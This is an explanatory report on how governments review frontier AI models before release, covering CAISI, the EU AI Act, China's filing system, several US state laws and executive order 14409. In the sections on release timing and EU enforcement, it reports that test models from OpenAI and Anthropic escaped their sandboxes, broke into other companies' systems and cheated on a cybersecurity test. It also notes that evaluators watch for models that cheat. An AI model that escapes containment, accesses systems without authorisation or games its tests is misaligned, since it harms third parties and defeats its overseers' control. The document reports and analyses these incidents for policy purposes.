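# Government review of frontier AI models before release, and how it is evaded under emergency pressure

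## What is pre-deployment government review, and what counts as evading it?

In a pre-deployment government review, a government, or someone working for one, examines an AI model before the developer makes it available to people outside the company. Reviewers look at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which can write software, answer specialist questions in biology and chemistry, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Lawmakers often define these models by the computing power used to train them, because a developer can calculate that before anyone knows what the finished model can do. The term covers reviews whether or not officials have the power to stop a release.

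In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is responsible for this review. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's task is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By late October 2026 the office had taken the new name used in the NIST page's title, but most of the documents from 2026 call it CAISI.

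### From training to release

A developer first trains the model by running a vast amount of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs become useful. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and tests the result.

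Internal deployment often comes next. The company's engineers use the model for real work, such as writing code, while nobody outside the company has access. The company may then offer a preview to selected customers and finally release the model to the public, usually through an app or a paid connection to its servers. Some developers also publish the model's weights, which makes it "open-weight".

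A review tied to the last of these stages can come too late, because a model can harm other companies before it is released. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet without authorisation and hacked into another company's systems. No human directed the intrusion; the models did it to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, called it the first publicly known incident of its kind.

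Publishing a model's weights raises a different problem because the developer can't take them back. A company that runs a model on its own servers can't undo what users have already done with it, but it can prevent more of it by adding a filter, closing an abusive customer's account or switching the model off. Once people have downloaded the weights, their copies sit on machines the company doesn't control, and anyone with modest skill can retrain a copy until it stops refusing requests. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and according to NIST, CAISI has published an assessment of it. Such an assessment can help an American firm decide whether to use the model, but it can't take the model out of circulation.

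### How much power the government has

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. Before that date, it could have any of the following duties to the government, listed from weakest to strongest.

1. Notice. The company tells officials that the model exists and when it will come out. They can prepare, and that is all they can do.
2. Consultation. The company also has to discuss its plans and hear objections. It remains free to ignore them.
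3. Access for testing. The company gives officials a working model, or a connection to one, early enough for them to try it.
4. Evaluation. Officials run the tests and reach a finding about what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold.
5. Conditions. Officials can require changes on the strength of that finding, such as a stronger filter or a first month restricted to vetted customers.
6. Prior approval, or licensing. The company may not release the model until a public authority consents. If 1 June arrives without an answer, everything depends on the law's expiry rule, the provision on what follows when a review period ends with no decision.

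An agency with too few staff can have access to a model for weeks and learn very little. Access is easy to confuse with evaluation, and companies have some reason to encourage the confusion, since handing over a model makes for a good announcement. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws this distinction, noting that leading AI companies had promised access to outside evaluators but that it was still unclear how anyone would make the results useful.

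The largest step on the list is from evaluation to conditions, because that is when the government gains a say in whether and how a model is released. Before that, the developer decides, however much officials know.

Whether a company must take part is a separate question. A government can run thorough evaluations under an agreement that any developer may leave, or it can require only notice and back that requirement with heavy fines. CAISI's arrangement is of the first kind. It reaches the fourth step and relies on persuasion beyond that. NIST says one purpose of the agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements".

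### What an evaluator does with a model

An evaluator needs access to the model, and preferably to more than the version customers will get. Developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI, according to NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

A finished commercial model will probably refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. The refusal shows that the safeguards worked against that wording on that day, but not what the model could have told a more persistent questioner. Evaluators can measure the model's underlying ability when the safeguards are off, and how much effort it takes to get past them when they are on. A regulator needs both measurements for a model that stays on the company's servers. For an open-weight release, the underlying ability matters far more, because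 people who download the model can remove the safeguards themselves.

Much of the measuring uses benchmarks, which are standardised tests for models. One example is DualChem, which the data company Scale AI built in partnership with CAISI and released on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, curated by experts and checked by reviewers with doctoral-level training. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, so the same one could come from a chemist making a useful material or from someone making a weapon. Scale keeps the questions private because a model trained on them can score well without having the skill.

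Scale ran about 30 frontier models through the test. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, even when a model identified that a question might serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. How often models answered also did not track the balance of risk and benefit as the researchers had expected.

A score of 67% on DualChem describes the model and cannot directly establish uplift, the help a person gets from a model beyond what that person already knows. To measure uplift, an evaluator would give the same task to people with and without the model, then compare how far each group got. Such studies are slow and expensive, and the methods are unsettled. NIST opened its first draft guidance on them, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment on 24 November 2026, with a deadline the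 following February. Automated benchmarks are easier, but NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices even for these "are only beginning to emerge". This is a problem for anyone who favours prior approval, because officials would be blocking products based on measurements that NIST itself considers immature, and equally for anyone who treats a passed test as proof of safety.

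Agents, models that carry out long sequences of actions on their own, are even harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether the agent had booked the right flight. An evaluator who doesn't read every step can miss a serious mistake along the way. Evaluators also have to watch for models that cheat, a problem CAISI has written about on its research blog.

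Specialists from other parts of government can join CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of officials from several agencies who work on AI and national security. According to NIST, the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This suits questions about weapons, but it makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

### How the United States came to test models

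The first American attempt at a compulsory scheme was executive order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about current and planned training runs, who held the model weights and how they guarded them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its dangerous behaviour. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The initial threshold was 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. On the scale above, this was notice with documents attached, and the order gave nobody the power to hold back a release.

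The executive order lasted less than fifteen months. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal what it called a "dangerous executive order", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). A president can remove a duty that a predecessor created by executive order, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

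The voluntary arrangements proved more durable. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) described as the first of their kind. Each company signed a memorandum that set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after public release. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). The institute later ran joint pre-deployment tests with its British counterpart, according to NIST.

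These agreements remained in place after the order ended and the institute changed its name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025, and the headline of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the new body as "pro-innovation, pro-science". But according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core function of testing frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers stayed largely the same.

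On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the existing ones to match the Trump administration's priorities. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier developer was now taking part, though its list of five leaves out Meta. NIST reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

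That count comes from the agency itself, which gave no list of models and no breakdown. The agreements cover assessments after release as well as before, so nobody outside can tell how many of the 40 were pre-deployment reviews. Checking has since become harder. By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, according to an Associated Press article of 8 November. The article puts the office's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. CAISI had no permanent head, having lost one director within days in April and the next after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics in the article feared political interference with the findings, while others thought the connection might bring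 CAISI money and attention.

Executive order 14409 has since led to a voluntary testing framework. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

### Avoidance, violation and exception

People use "evasion" for at least three different things. To separate them, suppose a law requires developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 operations for sixty days of government testing before offering it to the public.

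Company A finishes such a model and, without submitting it for review, sells it under contract to forty large corporations as a "research preview". Tens of thousands of employees are soon using a model the government hasn't reviewed, but Company A has done nothing illegal because the law covers only offers to the public. This is avoidance, which means arranging a release so that the review does not legally apply.

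Company B submits its model. On day twenty of the sixty-day review, it hears that a competitor will launch within the week, and it releases the model to everyone that night. This is a violation. Waiting the full sixty days but giving the testers a weaker model than the one it meant to sell would also be a violation, because misleading the reviewers defeats the review just as skipping it does.

Company C has a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. On day ten of the model's review, foreign hackers begin shutting down hospitals. The president uses a clause in the law to cut the remaining fifty days to three, so that the hospitals' defenders can have the model. This is an emergency exception, because the government itself shortened the review and Company C neither broke a rule nor exploited a gap in one.

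In all three cases a model reaches users without the testing that the law was meant to secure, so people tend to call all of them evasion. But the remedies have little in common. A legislature can address Company A's case by rewriting a definition. Company B's case calls for inspectors who detect violations and penalties large enough to deter them. No fine on developers would address the third case, because the decision belongs to the government, and only limits on the government's own power can constrain it.

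The lines between these cases can shift. If a court ruled that forty corporations and their staff count as "the public", Company A's avoidance would have been a violation all along. If Company C had invented or exaggerated the emergency to get its exception, it would have misled the authorities, making its case much closer to Company B's.

A developer that withheld its next model from CAISI would fit none of these descriptions, because CAISI's agreements are voluntary. They impose no legal duty for the developer to avoid or violate, or for the government to waive. Strictly speaking, a developer can evade review only where a law requires it to do something before release.

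## What does the law already require before a model is released?

As of 4 December 2026, no law in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get a public authority's consent before releasing a frontier model. China comes closest, because officials there run a filing system much like a licensing system, although they look mainly at what a chatbot says and much less at what it could help someone do. EU officials have wide powers to examine a model, and even to keep it off the market, but they can choose whether to use them. California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish or report information.

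The company in our example plans to release a model on 1 June. Each law's place on the scale from notice to licensing depends on whether it requires an official to see, evaluate or approve the model before that date.

### What the EU's AI Act asks of the developer

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at a given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

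The company's first duty is to notify the Commission. *Article 52* of the Act requires it to do so within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the recital behind the second half of that rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers reserve computing power long in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold. The company may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported. Officials should therefore know by 1 June that the model exists, but they need not have seen it.

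artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires self-assessment by the company, which must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and intrusion, and report serious incidents.

The article is short, and a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, fills in the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety and security chapter. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the process in that chapter applies before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model in the EU or significantly updating an old one. *The EU's general purpose AI code of practice*, by the law firm BCLP, describes the main document this process produces, the Safety and Security Model Report, which sets out the systemic risks the company identified, how it analysed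 them and what it did about them. Signatories give the report to the Commission's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

Under the Code, a signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days after that deadline if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report without delay. Our company could therefore release on 1 June and hand over the full analysis about three weeks later. Signatories also prepare technical documentation before release and keep it for at least ten years, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that the AI Office gets it on request, so it may never reach an official.

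Signing the Code is optional, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the duties behind it and show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Either way, the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to read the report or agree with it before releasing the model.

### When EU officials can test or block a model

Under the Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the company is complying, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientists. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. The article does not make evaluation a routine step before release.

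Once officials decide to evaluate a model, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets them demand access to the model's weights, its source code and the machines it runs on. This access can match or exceed what the company's own employees have. Officials can also have the company switch off logging so that it can't watch what they test, and the company can't leave technical restrictions in place that materially impede the evaluation. On paper, these powers are much stronger than those of CAISI, which has only the access that its agreements and the developers' goodwill provide.

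There are then two routes to stopping a release. The ordinary one is *Article 93* on the Commission's site, which lets the Commission request that a company reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under *Article 101* in the same collection, a company that ignores a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing access for an evaluation and to supplying misleading information.

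The faster route is an interim order under the implementing regulation. The Commission can use one to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the company appears on first examination to have broken the Act. This is the closest EU law comes to a power to halt a launch on 31 May.

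This still isn't prior approval, because the release goes ahead unless the Commission acts. The order also requires an apparent infringement, so the Commission can't block a model simply for being dangerous. In practice that may matter little, since a company that releases a very dangerous model has probably failed in its duty to reduce systemic risk. A more serious weakness is that the order's legal basis is open to challenge. The Act empowers the Commission to write "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, and a company facing an interim ban could argue that this doesn't include the power to impose one. Courts have not yet settled the point.

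The AI Office may not have enough people to use these powers. In a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### What changed on 2 August 2026

The developers' duties had applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. In May 2026, while it still lacked that power, it was seeking access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at cyberattacks that the company had shared only with selected partners. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and still had no access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already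 tested the model, although no comparable statute backs the institute. OpenAI had voluntarily offered the Commission access to its own cyber model.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that from 2 August the AI Office could demand documents, run evaluations, require corrective steps and issue fines. In its answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission wrote that it would still try informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first, and might use the new powers if those fell short.

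The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers of advanced models about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. By mid-September the Commission was also building secure test environments to examine models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cited the German news site Heise.

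The harder cases concern models that escaped during testing. OpenAI's had broken into the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. In mid-October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules. A few days later, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied at all.

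The dispute is over how the Act defines a "general-purpose AI model". The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so on one reading the Act does not yet regulate a model that escapes from a laboratory test. But Article 55 expressly requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model. That clause would have very little effect if everything before release were exempt, so the broader reading is more persuasive, at least for a model that later goes on sale. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also supports a broader reading for internal deployment. It applies the rules to models that a company uses for internal processes essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights.

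Incident reports have a similar problem. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the duty to report depends on how one reads "serious incident". OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and had not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that companies had been sending in reports, but ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In early November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

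Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. In four months of enforcement, the Commission had asked many questions but imposed no fine. It asked all of the known questions about escaped models after they had escaped.

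### China's filing system

Chinese rules apply according to the service a company offers, regardless of the model's size. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires providers of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and a filing. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, has in practice treated public chatbots as such services.

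For a company with its own model, the process that grew up around Article 17 runs roughly as follows.

1. The company tests itself against a technical standard. The 2024 version, TC260-003, called for a bank of at least 2,000 questions. From a random sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. A second bank held questions that the model should refuse, and it had to refuse at least 95% of those sampled.
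2. It sends the provincial office of the CAC a report on this assessment, along with the test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its rules for labelling training data.
3. Provincial officials check the file and try the service themselves. They then pass it to the CAC in Beijing, which can ask for changes.
4. If the CAC accepts the filing, it gives the service a number and adds it to a public list.
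5. The company separately files details of its algorithm. Rules from 2022 set the deadline for this at ten working days after the service starts, so this part can follow the launch.

A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has already filed usually goes through a shorter local registration.

The Chinese word for the procedure, *beian*, means putting something on record. Article 17 doesn't explicitly require a company to get permission, but companies have acted as if it did. Baidu, the search company, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after regulators had cleared a first group of services. A developer that can't launch until officials accept its filing is in effect waiting for approval. Our company would have to postpone its 1 June release if Chinese regulators hadn't responded by then.

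China requires prior approval for public chatbots, and officials handle the product before its release. They mostly check for the 31 risks listed in the 2024 standard, which begins with content that offends against "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of other people's rights. A model could pass all of these checks and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The system also has little control over models deployed in other ways. The Interim Measures don't cover internal deployment, and a company that only publishes weights for download abroad is probably not offering a service to the Chinese public.

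### Three American states

California's law, SB 53, followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He also asked a group of experts for advice, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as implementing their recommendations and as much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

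SB 53 applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must review it every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with their reasons. Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, including its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

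The transparency report is the only one of these duties tied to a release. Developers must publish it before deployment or "concurrently", so our company could put it online on 1 June in the same minute as the model. Developers must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every quarter. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes these summaries as part of a "continuous feedback loop". The fine for a violation is at most $1 million.

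*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach. It argues that a law that produces evidence is a sensible first step, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. Under this approach, companies design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check the claims. But SB 53 is much weaker on checking than on disclosure. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but gives no official a right to test the model, which makes false statements hard to catch. *Trust but Verify* concedes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

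The legislature's June 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although each developer would have judged that risk itself. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment, which became law in March 2026, removed the prohibition and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the result because it spared developers conflicting state rules.

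The duties under New York's RAISE Act start on 1 January 2027 and closely resemble California's. Large developers must have a framework, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* notes that all frontier developers must produce a transparency report before deployment. The framework must also address catastrophic risk from internal use. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* adds that substantially modified models need a new report. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, far less than in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees them. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

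Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026), comparing the three laws for George Washington University, found no other American jurisdiction with such a requirement and thought the states had coordinated on purpose. An audit can reveal that a company ignores its own framework, which the other two laws would not reliably expose. But the audit covers practices, and a company with excellent practices can still build a model that behaves in ways it did not expect.

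CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a federal draft borrows from the same state laws. In both California and New York, our company could release the model on 1 June without any official having examined it.

In the table, a dash marks a figure that remains unconfirmed.

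| Law | Trigger | What the developer submits | To whom | Before or after release | Power to stop a release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Notification; from Code signatories, a Model Report | European Commission (AI Office) | Notification within two weeks of crossing the threshold or knowing it will be crossed; full report by release or up to 15 business days later | Yes, case by case; no routine approval | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
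| China's Interim Measures | Public generative service able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment, test questions, blocked keywords; algorithm details | Provincial CAC office, then the CAC in Beijing | Assessment before release in practice; algorithm filing up to ten working days after | Yes, by not accepting the filing | Suspension of the service; fines depend on other laws, with up to 100,000 yuan under the 2022 algorithm rules |
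| California SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Framework, transparency report, incident reports, summaries of internal risk | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Transparency report before or at release; incident reports after discovery | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much as in California | Framework, transparency report, incident reports | The public; office in the Department of Financial Services | Transparency report before release; incident reports within 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
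| Illinois SB 315 (signed 6 July 2026) | Similar scope to the other two states | Safety practices, for audit | Independent auditor | Audit covers practices, not a particular release | None reported | – |

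## How did the voluntary US review of 2026 work in practice?

Congress has passed no law requiring a federal review, so in 2026 the US government relied on a good deal of pressure and an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme. Within four weeks of the order's signing, OpenAI had postponed a public launch because the White House asked it to.

The pressure started before the order existed. That spring Anthropic wanted to add more companies to Project Glasswing, the programme through which it shared its Mythos model. *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, by the blogger TheZvi, reports that the White House said no. Anthropic complied, although it was far from clear that the White House had any legal power to refuse.

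### What executive order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. He had pulled an earlier version over concerns about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* says the unsigned draft allowed 90 days of government review, which the final text cut to 30.

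Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting White House advisers and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST, which houses CAISI.

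The criterion covers only hacking. As the order is worded, it would not cover a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

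Accounts differ on when the government gets access. The order's text allows for access up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the same timing. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) instead puts the 30 days before the model is "released more broadly", and Morrison Foerster puts them before "deployment".

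Suppose a company plans to give its model to trusted partners on 1 June and to the public on 1 July. The text counts the 30 days back from the partner release, so officials could have the model from 2 May, a month before any customer. If the 30 days were counted back from the public launch, officials might first see the model on 1 June, the same day as the partners. The text also sets no minimum period of access, so a developer that handed over the model for an afternoon would arguably be taking part. It also doesn't limit how long a model can stay with trusted partners before the public gets it.

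Developers get few procedural rights in return. The order sets no deadline for officials to answer and requires them to share their assessments only "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini concluded that a developer could do little to challenge a finding that its model is covered. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Under a widely quoted clause, nothing in section 3 of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration would have needed a statute to create such a requirement lawfully anyway, either an existing one, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new one from Congress.

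The clause only stops officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic suspend its two newest models.

### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

On 26 June, five weeks before the framework was due, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said only a small group of vetted partners would get it at first. According to a Reuters report in TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, the company limited the release at the government's request and shared the partners' details with the authorities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

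The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology made the request. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, which relies on reporting by The Guardian, says officials approved access customer by customer. It also says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick personally pressed Altman to get other agencies to sign off before even the limited release.

Altman did not object to extensive safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step towards wider availability and said that this degree of government control shouldn't become permanent. On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

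Under the order, developers and the government choose early partners together, so officials have some basis for being involved in the customer list. The order does not let them hold back the public launch once those partners have the model.

About 100 organisations had access by early August, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the policy consultant De Mooy (2026). The government had published no criteria for choosing them. The order's only guidance is that early access should promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A hospital network or a power company would easily meet that standard, but so would many businesses that just want the best model before their competitors. De Mooy expects that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate access.

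The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives a more political example. Under unpublished rules, an administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. This is hypothetical, and no one has reported anything like it, but the think tank's point is that the public would have no way of finding out.

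### The secret framework

Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that as late as 29 July it was still unresolved how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model and whether the scheme would really be voluntary. The White House finished the framework in early August, went through it with several large developers and declined to publish it. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers were calling the administration's approach "ad-hoc". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that smaller AI companies, which had not seen the rules, also complained. Representative Lori Trahan told Nolan that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

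Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Three unnamed people connected with the order spoke to Axios, and Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relayed their account. They said the framework covers closed models but not open-source ones. They also said that officials examine the model in a secure environment and that the developer's own employees face limits on using it during the 30-day review.

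If this is accurate, the limit on employees goes well beyond the text of the order, because it restricts internal deployment, which none of the American state laws does. The exemption for open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because developers can't recall open weights. It may have a practical reason, since many of the leading open models are Chinese and their developers are unlikely to send them to the NSA, but it also covers American open models.

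Later statements added few details. In late August the NSA's deputy director confirmed that the agency had an important role but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In mid-October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered, who had access to the text, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

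The US government had asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen*, a newsletter by Linford (2026), reports that it dropped the request around 11 October, citing a Reuters article that cites The Telegraph. For a time, the US government was apparently discouraging a second review by the better-funded of the two countries' institutes.

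CAISI also published fewer of its own findings. De Mooy writes that days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the office to stop publishing its assessments. The instruction isn't public, and it can't have covered every assessment. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* cites a CAISI judgement from July that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was about level with an American model released six months earlier. The instruction may have covered only American models, but no official has confirmed this.

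### How much of the review needs to be secret?

Some secrecy is easy to justify. Test questions have to stay private, as with Scale AI's chemistry benchmark, and a detailed list of the attacks a new model can carry out would help criminals. De Mooy accepts this and thinks pre-release security reviews are reasonable in principle, but she objects to secret criteria.

De Mooy compares the framework with export controls. For decades the government has published the thresholds at which those controls apply, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could look up the threshold to see whether it needed a licence. She wants something similar for AI, so that a developer can predict before training ends whether its model will face a review.

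But if a computing threshold is published, a company can plan a training run that ends just under it, then improve the model by cheaper methods that the threshold doesn't count. De Mooy raises this problem and would use the published figure only as a first screen, backed by tests of dangerous abilities and checks for later changes. A classified capability threshold is harder to game, but it also makes planning harder for honest developers and lets officials treat two similar models differently.

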